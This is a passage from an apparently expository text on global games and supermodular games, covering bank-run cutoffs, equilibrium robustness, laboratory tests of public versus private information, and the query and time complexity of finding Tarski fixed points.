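When errors are small, nearly everyone does the same thing. With σ = 0.01, 98% of depositors withdraw if θ is 0.48 and 2% do if θ is 0.52. Runs now depend on the state of the bank, but many are still wasteful, because everyone would be better off if all stayed whenever θ is between 0 and 1/2.

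### The marginal depositor

A depositor whose signal is exactly at the cutoff needs to know how many others have lower signals. The depositor can't tell from the signal whether its error was high or low, and so can't infer their rank. With two other depositors, the depositor's signal is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three, so zero, one or two others have lower signals with probability 1/3 each. With many depositors, the share of others with lower signals is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

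The share of signals below the cutoff k is Φ((k − θ)/σ). For a depositor with signal k, k − θ is that depositor's own error, so (k − θ)/σ has a standard normal distribution, and applying Φ to it gives a share that is uniform between 0 and 1. This marginal depositor therefore expects half the others to withdraw, wherever the cutoff is, and breaks even only if the cutoff is 1/2.

Morris and Shin extend this to games in which many identical players choose between two actions. Let π(l, θ) be the gain from the higher action when a share l of the others choose it, and suppose it rises with both l and θ. The cutoff θ* then solves

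∫₀¹ π(l, θ*) dl = 0,

whatever the distribution of the errors. This holds exactly if all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, and approximately for other priors if the errors are small. Players do not need to go through rounds of elimination to behave this way. They can estimate θ, assume that every share is equally likely, and choose the best action.

The rule is easy to apply to a firm whose lenders can either renew their loans or take collateral worth κ. A renewed loan pays 1 if the share of lenders who refuse to renew is at most θ/10, and 0 otherwise. If every share is equally likely, a renewed loan pays off with probability θ/10, so lenders renew when θ is above 10κ. Suppose θ has a standard normal distribution and signals are precise. Before anyone sees a signal, a loan without collateral is worth 0.50, but a loan with collateral of 0.1 is worth only 0.24. Collateral protects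 each lender in a default, but it makes lenders more likely to refuse renewal, which causes more defaults.

Tiny errors matter so much because depositors must also reason about each other's beliefs. Suppose there are two depositors, each of whom loses 1 by staying if the other withdraws, which gives the same cutoff. Let σ be 0.01 and let both have a signal of 0.4. Each is practically certain that θ is positive, so that both would gain if both stayed, and practically certain that the other is practically certain of this. But each further step must allow for the other depositor having a slightly worse signal. If "practically certain" means a probability of at least 90%, the chain holds for 22 steps and breaks at the 23rd. Morris and Shin show that such a chain eventually breaks for any probability above one half and any lower bound on θ. Elimination from below works because it never reaches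 a signal at which depositors can be confident at every step of the chain that the bank is good.

### Supermodular games with private information

Games in which players have private information, or types, are called Bayesian games. Vives proved in 1990 that if payoffs are supermodular for every combination of types, the Bayesian game is supermodular too, so it has equilibria in pure strategies. In 2007, Timothy Van Zandt and Vives went further under two additional conditions, which Vives summarises:

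- Each player's payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and the types.
- A player with a higher type expects the others to have higher types.

The game then has a largest and a smallest Bayesian equilibrium, and in both, players with higher types choose higher actions. Any other equilibria lie between these two but may lack this property. The largest and smallest equilibria both rise if players' beliefs about one another's types shift upward. Vives and Vravosinos point out that these beliefs need not come from a common prior.

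The bank run game meets these conditions if we treat a higher signal as a higher type, so depositors use cutoffs in its largest and smallest equilibria. Because the marginal depositor breaks even only when the cutoff is 1/2, these two equilibria are the same. This argument replaces the round-by-round elimination.

Vives attributes uniqueness to weaker complementarity. If everyone knows θ, a depositor's best cutoff equals the one the others use, for any cutoff from 0 to 1. With private errors, the best cutoff moves less than one for one with the others' cutoff. Near 1/2, it moves by 0.74 per unit when σ is 0.1 and by 0.53 when σ is 0.25.

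More realistic models of bank runs can violate increasing differences. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner added private signals to Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's model. Suppose 100 depositors each put in 1, and the bank promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws early. If 80 withdraw, they take all the money, and anyone who waits gets nothing. If all 100 try to withdraw, they share the money and get 1 each. The gain from withdrawing therefore falls from 1.25 to 1 as withdrawals rise from 80 to 100. But it still changes sign only once, from negative to positive, as more people withdraw. Morris and Shin report that Goldstein and Pauzner used this to prove that there is a unique equilibrium when the errors in the signals are uniformly distributed.

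People also often overlook the information that others' actions reveal. Suppose a market is good with probability 3/4, and an informed firm enters only if it is good. A second, uninformed firm earns 1 if it enters alongside the informed firm. If it enters alone, it loses 1 in a good market and 5 in a bad one. It would be alone only in a bad market, so its expected payoff from entry is 3/4 − 5/4 = −1/2, and it should stay out. A *cursed* player knows how often the informed firm enters but treats this as unrelated to whether the market is good. Such a player expects to lose 2 on average when entering alone, calculates an expected payoff of 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4, and enters.

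Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, replace best responses with cursed responses in iterated elimination. They prove that in supermodular Bayesian games, each player has a largest and a smallest surviving strategy, and that these form equilibria among cursed players. The theorem on bounds therefore does not depend on correct inference, although incorrect inference can move the bounds. It does not move them in the bank run, because the payoff is θ minus w and the expected value of a difference does not depend on how its two parts are correlated. Cursed depositors therefore use the same cutoff of 1/2.

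### When the form of the errors matters

Carlsson and van Damme proved their result for games with two players, who each have two actions and may have different payoffs. As the errors shrink, elimination leaves one equilibrium, whatever the distribution of the errors. If the game with known payoffs has two strict equilibria, the *risk-dominant* one survives. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is best against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action.

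In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extend the uniqueness result to games with any number of players and actions. They assume that payoffs are supermodular, that a higher θ favours higher actions, and that extreme values of θ make the lowest or highest action dominant. Only one strategy profile again survives as the errors vanish, but they warn that which profile survives may depend on fine details of the errors.

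A ring of three lenders shows how this can happen. A lender who stays loses 1 if the next lender in the ring withdraws, where lender 2 follows lender 1, lender 3 follows lender 2, and lender 1 follows lender 3. Apart from these losses, staying pays θ to lenders 1 and 2 but only θ − 0.3 to lender 3. Withdrawing pays 0. If everyone knows θ and it lies between 0.3 and 1, "all stay" and "all withdraw" are both equilibria.

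Now give the lenders private signals, and let their cutoffs be k₁, k₂ and k₃. Let s₁₂ be the standard deviation of the difference between the errors of lenders 1 and 2, and define s₂₃ and s₃₁ in the same way. At the cutoff, lender 1 believes that lender 2 withdraws with probability Φ((k₂ − k₁)/s₁₂), and breaks even if this equals k₁. As errors shrink, all three cutoffs approach a common value θ*, so k₂ − k₁ is approximately s₁₂Φ⁻¹(θ*). The other two differences follow in the same way. Going round the ring, the differences must add up to zero:

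s₁₂Φ⁻¹(θ*) + s₂₃Φ⁻¹(θ*) + s₃₁Φ⁻¹(θ* − 0.3) = 0.

| Errors | Common cutoff |
|---|---|
| All equally large | 0.60 |
| Lender 2's much larger than the others' | 0.50 |
| Lender 1's or lender 3's much larger than the others' | 0.65 |

The cutoff depends on the relative size of the errors, no matter how small they all are. If θ is 0.62, all three lenders stay when lender 2's information is the least precise and withdraw when lender 1's is.

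In the bank run, the form of the errors in players' signals doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected. According to Morris and Shin, it also doesn't matter in other symmetric two-action games with any number of players, in symmetric games with two players and three actions, or in the minimum-effort game, where signals select the equilibrium that maximises the potential. It does matter in a symmetric two-player game with four actions.

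Players may also be uncertain about each payoff separately instead of about a single number θ. Veiel showed in 2025 that in two-player supermodular games with this richer uncertainty, uniqueness depends on *better-response cycles*, in which players take turns changing their actions to raise their own payoffs and end up back where they started. If such a game has no better-response cycles and each player's payoff is quasiconcave in their own action, private signals select a unique outcome.

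Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, proves that a supermodular game has no better-response cycles if each payoff is a product f(own action) × g(other's action), which makes the payoff matrix rank one. We can choose f and g so that both are increasing. Each player then wants to move up when g is positive and down when it is negative, regardless of their current action. Once both players want to move up, each move strengthens the other's reason to continue, so play cannot return to its starting point. If they want to move in opposite directions, they either continue in opposite directions or end up moving in the same direction.

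With rank two, cycles are possible. Golden gives an example with three actions each and a cycle of six moves, and shows that no supermodular game has a cycle of four moves. The rank-one condition is restrictive. In the game where two partners choose effort and each receives the product of their efforts minus a cost, the condition holds only if the cost is proportional to effort. But that game has no cycles even when the condition fails, because it has a potential that rises with every move, so play can't return to where it started.

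### Robustness to any small doubt

In 1997, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed a more demanding test, which considers every way of making players slightly unsure of the payoffs instead of adding one type of error. An equilibrium is *robust to incomplete information* if, for every δ > 0, there is an ε > 0 such that whenever the original payoffs apply with probability at least 1 − ε, the game with incomplete information has an equilibrium in which players choose the original equilibrium actions with probability at least 1 − δ. In the remaining cases, payoffs can be anything. Kajii and Morris construct a game whose only Nash equilibrium is strict but fails this test.

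The potential helps to identify robust equilibria. Suppose the bank has n depositors, θ is known, and staying pays θ minus the share of the others who withdraw. If everyone starts by withdrawing and then depositors switch to staying one at a time, their gains add up to

(θ − 1) + (θ − (n − 2)/(n − 1)) + … + θ = n(θ − 1/2).

This sum is the difference in potential between "all stay" and "all withdraw". Profiles in between never have the highest potential, because each depositor who switches gains more than the last. So "all stay" maximises the potential when θ is above 1/2, and is then robust by a theorem of Takashi Ui. The sum also equals n times the average gain when every number of other stayers is equally likely, so the potential and the marginal depositor's uniform belief give the same cutoff.

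Many games have no exact potential. A *monotone potential* for a profile is a function that is highest only at that profile. When one player alone moves towards the profile, the function rises by no more than a positive multiple of that player's gain, and the multiple can differ between players. Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, prove that in two-action supermodular games, apart from knife-edge cases, a profile is robust if and only if it maximises a monotone potential. Oyama and Takahashi (2024) show that the equivalence holds even in knife-edge cases for the lowest and highest profiles, but not for those in between.

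This test is strict in the ring of lenders. Suppose the lenders switch from withdrawing to staying one at a time, and set all the multiples to 1. A monotone potential for "all stay" can rise by no more than the total gain along any route. On the worst route, two lenders switch before the lender they depend on, so the gains total 3θ − 0.3 − 2. This is positive only if θ is above about 0.77, and unequal multiples do not lower this threshold. By the same reasoning, "all withdraw" is robust only if θ is below about 0.43, so neither equilibrium is robust between these two values.

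Even a robust equilibrium can disappear under a different kind of small doubt. Suppose the two depositors again have signals of 0.7, but each thinks the other's signal is slightly lower than their own with probability 0.9 and slightly higher with probability 0.1. Depositors with negative signals withdraw. A depositor with a signal just above 0 thinks there is a 90% chance that the other has a negative signal, and so withdraws too. The same reasoning applies to successively higher signals up to 0.9, so both depositors withdraw at 0.7. They do so even though, if the gaps between signals are small enough, each is sure that θ is about 0.7, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on for as many steps as we like.

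Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a general version of this in 2007. Suppose that, for each action, players can conceive of payoffs that would make it dominant. Then for any rationalizable action, some arbitrarily small change in a player's beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one. This does not contradict Kajii and Morris, who count doubts as small only if the original payoffs are very likely under a prior that all players share. Weinstein and Yildiz require only that a player's beliefs stay close to the original ones up to some finite level. In the example, the two depositors could not share a prior, since each thinks the other is probably the more pessimistic one. Small doubts alone therefore do not select an equilibrium, and the cutoff of 1/2 depends on the marginal depositor having no idea of their own rank.

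### Public information

Depositors also lose this ignorance of their rank when they share information, for example because they read the same newspaper. Suppose everyone knows that θ is normally distributed with mean y and standard deviation τ before they see their private signals. Morris and Shin show that depositors can use a cutoff κ for their expectation of θ if

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

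There is only one such cutoff for every y if and only if γ is at most 2π, about 6.3.

If σ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, γ is 3.5 and the equilibrium is unique. If τ is 0.15 instead, γ is 11.7, and with y = 1/2 there are three cutoffs, at 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. So public news can restore multiple equilibria even if it is less precise than each depositor's own signal. A depositor who expects θ to be 0.93 knows that the public estimate was 0.5, so she concludes that most others are less optimistic than she is. If the others withdraw whenever they expect less than 0.93, most of them will withdraw, and staying only just breaks even.

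Public news also has a disproportionate effect when the equilibrium is unique. With τ = 0.2, if y falls from 1/2 to 1/3, the private signal a depositor needs to stay rises from 0.5 to 0.94. If the depositor cared only about what the news implies for θ, it would rise to 0.54. The rest of the increase comes from knowing that everyone else has seen the same bad news.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared public and private information in the laboratory. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), gives detailed results for 25 sessions of 15 students. Students chose between a safe action that paid 20 or 50 and a risky action that paid Y if at least 15(80 − Y)/Z of them chose it, and nothing otherwise. Z was 60 or 100, and Y was a random number from 10 to 90. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in 12 each student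 saw a private signal within 10 of Y. Each session had 16 rounds of ten decisions.

The risky action corresponds to staying in the bank. With public information, any threshold for taking the risky action, from the safe payoff up to 73 (if Z is 100) or 76 (if Z is 60), is an equilibrium, but with private information there is only one equilibrium. The table shows the average value of Y above which the risky action succeeded among students without previous experience.

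| Safe payoff | Z | Predicted, private information | Observed, private information | Observed, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 60 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 60 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

Public information made less difference than the theory allows. After controlling for other differences between sessions, thresholds were only 2.45 units lower with public information, which made success about 3 percentage points more likely. Thresholds varied between sessions by about the same amount in both conditions, although the theory permits multiple equilibria only with public information. Within sessions, outcomes were easier to predict with public information. A single value of Y separated all failures from all successes in 24 of 26 cases, compared with 9 of 24 with private information, where random signals blurred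 the boundary.

The theory of global games predicted the direction of changes better than the thresholds themselves. Thresholds rose with the safe payoff and fell when the risky action needed fewer participants, as predicted. But when the safe payoff was 50, students took the risky action at values 8 to 11 units below the prediction, even with private information. When the safe payoff was 20, thresholds were about 5 units lower in groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that those groups had come to trust one another to take the risk after coordinating close to the lowest possible threshold.

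## Finding an equilibrium by computer: how many steps it takes

The depositors in the bank run had to find only one number, the cutoff of 1/2. Other supermodular games have many more candidates to check. If ten firms each choose a price in whole cents up to $10,000, there are 10⁶⁰ combinations of prices. Tarski's theorem guarantees that at least one combination is an equilibrium, but it does not provide a quick way to find one.

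Computer scientists study finding an equilibrium as a search on a k-dimensional grid, where each point is a list of k whole numbers from 1 to n. A map f sends every grid point to a grid point and is monotone, meaning that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). The task is to find a fixed point, where f(x) = x. The computer gets information about f through *queries*, in which it picks a point x and receives f(x).

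In a game, f(x) lists the players' best responses to the profile x, taking the smallest when several tie. For the ten firms, k is 10 and n is 1,000,000. The grid is enormous, but writing down one of its points takes only about 60 digits. Computer scientists therefore count a method as fast, or *polynomial*, if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of k × log n. Logarithms in this section are to base 2, so log n is about 20 for the ten firms.

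### Every monotone map is a game

A method that finds fixed points of monotone maps also finds equilibria. Kousha Etessami, Christos Papadimitriou, Aviad Rubinstein and Mihalis Yannakakis proved the converse in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*. For any monotone map f, let player 1 choose a grid point x and player 2 choose a grid point y, with payoffs

player 1: −Σⱼ (xⱼ − yⱼ)²

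player 2: −Σⱼ (yⱼ − fⱼ(x))².

Player 1's best response is to copy y, and player 2's is to choose f(x). In equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so the equilibria correspond exactly to the fixed points of f. The game is supermodular. The only part of player 2's payoff that involves both players' choices is the sum of the terms 2yⱼfⱼ(x), which have increasing differences because f is monotone. Each player's payoff is also a sum of terms, each involving only one coordinate of that player's own action, so it is supermodular in that action.

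In a game, unlike in a monotone map in general, a player's best response does not depend on that player's own current action, so a computer can leave one player out of the search and fill in that player's best response at each step. With two firms that each set one price, the computer then searches over only one firm's price. Dang, Qi and Ye (2020), in *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games*, use this method to leave out the player with the most actions.

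If actions are continuous, the computer can search a fine grid for an approximate equilibrium. As long as payoffs do not change too abruptly, making the permitted error ten times smaller requires ten times as many grid points along each dimension.

### Repeated best response

The simplest method starts at the lowest point and applies f repeatedly. No coordinate ever decreases, and each round raises at least one coordinate by at least 1 until the process reaches a fixed point. The process therefore stops within k(n − 1) rounds, and since f gives the smallest best responses, it stops at the smallest equilibrium.

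It can take exactly that long. Suppose firm 1 always wants to match firm 2's price, and firm 2 always wants to charge one cent more than firm 1, up to a limit of $10,000. If both start at one cent, their prices in cents go from (1, 1) to (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and so on. They reach the only equilibrium, where both charge $10,000, after 1,999,998 rounds. Adding one digit to the price limit would require about ten times as many rounds, so the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of digits.

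This game is dominance-solvable, like the price game between the two coffee firms. But the coffee firms' best responses have a slope of 1/4, so ten rounds would narrow a range of a million cents to less than one cent. With a slope of 0.999, the same narrowing would take about 13,800 rounds.

### Binary search

On a line of n points, a computer can start by querying the middle point m. If f(m) is above m, there must be a fixed point above m, because f sends every point above m to a point at or above f(m). Likewise, if f(m) is below m, there must be a fixed point below m. Each query halves the part of the line left to search, so about log n queries are enough.

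On a two-dimensional grid, the computer first does this within the middle row. Take a grid with 7 points a side and the map

f(x, y) = (⌊(x + y)/2⌋ + 1, ⌊(x + y)/3⌋ + 2),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and any value above 7 becomes 7.

| Query | Answer | Where the search continues |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (5, 4) | in the row y = 4, with x from 5 to 7 |
| (6, 4) | (6, 5) | at points at or above (6, 5) |
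| (7, 6) | (7, 6) | nowhere, because this is a fixed point |

The computer searches the middle row for a point whose first coordinate f leaves unchanged. It finds (6, 4), which f maps to (6, 5). Since f is monotone, it maps every point at or above (6, 4) to a point at or above (6, 5). By Tarski's theorem, at least one of the six points at or above (6, 5) is therefore a fixed point. The computer repeats the procedure on those six points and happens to find a fixed point at once. Repeatedly applying f from (1, 1) would have taken seven queries.

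In general, searching a row takes about log n queries, and the computer halves the grid about log n times, so the total is about (log n)² queries. Each further dimension multiplies the total by about log n, so k dimensions take about (log n)ᵏ queries. The table compares the two methods for n = 1,000,000, leaving out constant factors.

| Dimensions | Repeated best response | Recursive binary search |
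|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 400 |
| 3 | 3 million | 8,000 |
| 5 | 5 million | 3.2 million |
| 6 | 6 million | 64 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 10 trillion |

### The smallest equilibrium is harder to find

The binary search found the fixed point (7, 6), but the smallest one is (6, 5). Binary search can miss the smallest fixed point, and Etessami and colleagues show that no quick method is guaranteed to find it.

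Suppose f maps each integer from 0 to N to an integer in that range, with f(N) = N and f(x) equal to either x or x + 1 for every x below N. Then N is a fixed point, and finding it takes no search. Finding the smallest fixed point may require querying every number below N, because even if f(x) = x + 1 at every number queried so far, a skipped number could be a fixed point.

Knowing the formula for f does not help. Take a logical formula with m variables, and let each number from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1 stand for one way of making the variables true or false. Let f(x) = x if x makes the formula true and x + 1 otherwise, and let f(2ᵐ) = 2ᵐ. The smallest fixed point is below 2ᵐ exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time method exists for these problems.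 Finding the smallest or largest equilibrium is therefore NP-hard, even with two players who each choose a single number.

The same example shows why uniqueness is hard to check, because 2ᵐ is the only fixed point exactly when no assignment of truth values makes the formula true. Dang and colleagues prove that an algorithm that can only query the function may need roughly as many queries as the sum of the grid's side lengths to decide whether a known fixed point is the only one.

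The extremal equilibria matter most to the theory, but they are the hardest to compute. Conditions on payoffs, such as the dominant-diagonal condition, are useful partly because they can establish uniqueness without a search.

### Listing every equilibrium

*Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements* (Echenique, 2007) gave the first non-trivial algorithm for finding all pure equilibria. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) describes it for games with two actions. The algorithm finds the smallest equilibrium, forces one player to move up, and lets the others respond upward until none of them wants to move. It then checks whether the result is an equilibrium of the original game and repeats the procedure from there, trying every player as the one forced to move.

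In the earlier game with six players on a network, nobody chooses convention b in the smallest equilibrium. Forcing player 2 to choose b leads player 3 to follow, but the resulting set, {2, 3}, is not an equilibrium. Forcing player 4 as well leads player 5 to follow and gives the equilibrium {2, 3, 4, 5}. Forcing player 1 instead of player 4 leads player 6 to follow and gives {1, 2, 3, 6}. From either of these two sets, forcing one more player leads all six to choose b.

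The algorithm cannot miss an equilibrium. Suppose the search has reached a profile x below some equilibrium z, so at least one player's action is higher in z than in x. If the computer raises that player's action by one step, the others' upward responses never take them past z, because z is an equilibrium and best responses rise with others' actions. The search therefore moves closer to z until it reaches it.

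A complete list can still take a long time to produce. Dall'Asta finds that on large random networks, the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players. In *Equilibrium computation in discrete network games*, Leung (2020) reduces the work by using players who have a dominant action. If player 2 always chose b, for example, the network would split into player 3, the pair 4 and 5, and the pair 1 and 6. The computer could then check 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 combinations instead of 32.

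### How many queries are necessary

For two dimensions, Etessami and colleagues proved that every method needs at least order (log n)² queries, even if it makes random choices. They hide the fixed point on a path that climbs from the lowest corner of the grid to the highest. The function f moves points on the path along it towards the fixed point. It moves all other points diagonally towards the path, so a query there reveals only which side the path is on. Finding the fixed point requires finding about log n points on the path, and each of those takes about log n queries.

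They conjectured that k dimensions require about (log n)ᵏ queries, which would have made binary search the best possible method. But in 2022, Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani solved the three-dimensional problem with order (log n)² queries. In March 2026, Chen, Li and Yannakakis did the same for four dimensions in *The Mystery Deepens*. It then seemed possible that an exponent of 2 was enough for any number of dimensions.

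Chen, Li and colleagues showed in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (October 2026) that the exponent of log n grows with k, but slowly. For k ≥ 3, the number of queries needed is at least of order (log n)^(½⌈log k⌉) and at most of order 5ᵏ(log n)^⌈log k⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The lower bound implies that no method that relies only on queries is polynomial in both k and log n.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*, independently proved that no single exponent is enough for every number of dimensions. Their argument resembles searching for a page in a book by checking whether to go forward or back, except that each check requires solving a separate fixed-point problem. The number of checks is then multiplied by the number of steps each problem takes, even if one works on several problems at once. They build such a search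 into a single monotone map with about four times as many dimensions, and each repetition of this construction raises the exponent by one.

*Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends bounds of this kind to quantum computers. *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is $\Omega(\log^3 n)$-Hard* (Zólomy, 2026) gives a more compact construction that only triples the number of dimensions. Together with the upper bounds of Chen and colleagues, this result settles the exponent in many cases for methods that make no random choices. Zólomy also notes that AI helped with the proofs of several of the other recent lower bounds.

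| Dimensions | Queries needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | log n |
| 2 to 4 | (log n)² |
| 5 | between (log n)² and (log n)³ |
| 6 to 10 | (log n)³ |
| 11 to 17 | between (log n)³ and (log n)⁴ |
| 18 to 22 | (log n)⁴ |

When five firms each set one price, a computer can leave out one firm and search four dimensions, so on the order of (log n)² queries are enough.

### Halving the number of dimensions

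Recursive binary search gets its exponent of k from removing one dimension at a time. The method of Chen and colleagues roughly halves the number of dimensions at each level, so it needs only about log k levels. It works as follows:

1. Fix one coordinate at its middle value, which leaves a slice with d = k − 1 dimensions. To discard half the grid, it is enough to find a point p in the slice with f(p) ≥ p or f(p) ≤ p. The other coordinates of p do not have to stay the same, as they did in the binary search.
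2. Assume that every slice of the grid, including this one, has exactly one fixed point. Earlier work showed that a method for this special case can be converted into one for all monotone maps.
3. Keep track of the points that could still be this slice's fixed point, given the answers so far. Call such a point a "down" candidate if f could still lower the fixed coordinate there, and an "up" candidate if f could still raise it. A point can be both.
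4. Pick one of the other coordinates and try to separate the candidates along it, so that no down candidate is higher than any up candidate. A pair that violates this is a bad pair. Once there are no bad pairs, a search with one dimension fewer finishes the slice.
5. To remove bad pairs, find a cluster of down candidates and a cluster of up candidates that lie on opposite sides of some point in every coordinate. There are always two such clusters for which eliminating either one removes at least a fraction 1/2ᵈ of the bad pairs. A search with fewer than d/2 dimensions eliminates one of them.
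6. Repeat the previous step until no bad pairs remain, which takes a number of rounds of order d2ᵈ log n.

For 30 dimensions, this method reduces the exponent of log n to 5, compared with 30 for binary search and 11 for the best method known in March 2026. But the factor 5ᵏ is then about 10²¹, so the method is most useful when there are few dimensions and each has a vast number of points.

### Queries and computing time

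These results count only queries, not the computation between them, so a method that needs few queries may still be slow. A lower bound on queries also does not rule out a fast method that uses the formula for f. For the two coffee firms, for example, a computer given the formula can solve p = (12 + p)/4 without any search.

Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) address computing time directly in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*. They start from the problem of finding the end of a very long line of points. A program gives the next and the previous point on the line, and a number that rises at every step shows how far along a point is. They convert any such line into a monotone map whose fixed points reveal where the line ends. A fast method for finding fixed points would therefore find the ends of such lines much faster than anyone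 believes possible. OpenAI's ChatGPT 6-Astra discovered the first version of the conversion, which was very complex, and Batziou and colleagues simplified and extended it.

It follows that, if any one of several assumptions holds, no polynomial-time method can find a fixed point, and so none can find an equilibrium of every supermodular game. One assumption is that finding the end of a line takes close to exponential time in the worst case. Others come from cryptography. One set, for example, implies that nobody can greatly speed up repeated squaring in modular arithmetic, which some encryption schemes rely on, and that a standard way of making proofs non-interactive is secure.

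The strongest of these assumptions imply that the time needed grows roughly like M^(log M), where M is the length of the description of f. This is faster than any polynomial in M but much slower than 2ᴹ. For M = 1,000, M^(log M) is about 10³⁰ and 2ᴹ is about 10³⁰¹.

### What this means for players

The convergence theorems for adaptive players give no useful limit on how long convergence takes. The two firms that raised their prices one cent at a time would need almost 5,500 years if they revised their prices once a day.

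A cleverer learning rule would help those two firms but could not solve the problem in general. If players learn about the game only by observing everyone's best responses to the profiles they try, each round of play is one query, so the lower bounds also apply to them, even if they coordinate their experiments perfectly. Players who know all the payoffs could calculate an equilibrium, but the result on computing time limits them too. So when actions have many dimensions and many levels, supermodularity alone is not a good reason to expect players to reach equilibrium in a reasonable time.

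These are worst-case results, however, and the hard games are artificial. When best responses have slopes well below 1, as in many price games, even simple adjustment converges quickly.

The worry also disappears when each coordinate has only a few levels, because repeated best response takes at most k(n − 1) rounds. The two partners, who each choose among four effort levels, need at most six rounds if they start at the lowest. In two-action games, players moving one at a time can always reach an equilibrium in at most two moves each. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2026) studies workers whose efforts complement one another and who share in the reward. For any given contract, a computer can find the largest equilibrium in polynomial time for any number of workers.

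A game's special structure can also make an equilibrium easier to compute. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) analyses a supermodular game in which n agents share data, and gives a method that finds the largest equilibrium in about n² steps by settling one agent's choice at a time.

The search was small in the experiments. In the tax experiment with the highest penalty, for example, best responses come close to equilibrium in five rounds. Many students were still not that close after 60 rounds, so the way people learn held them back, not the size of the search.
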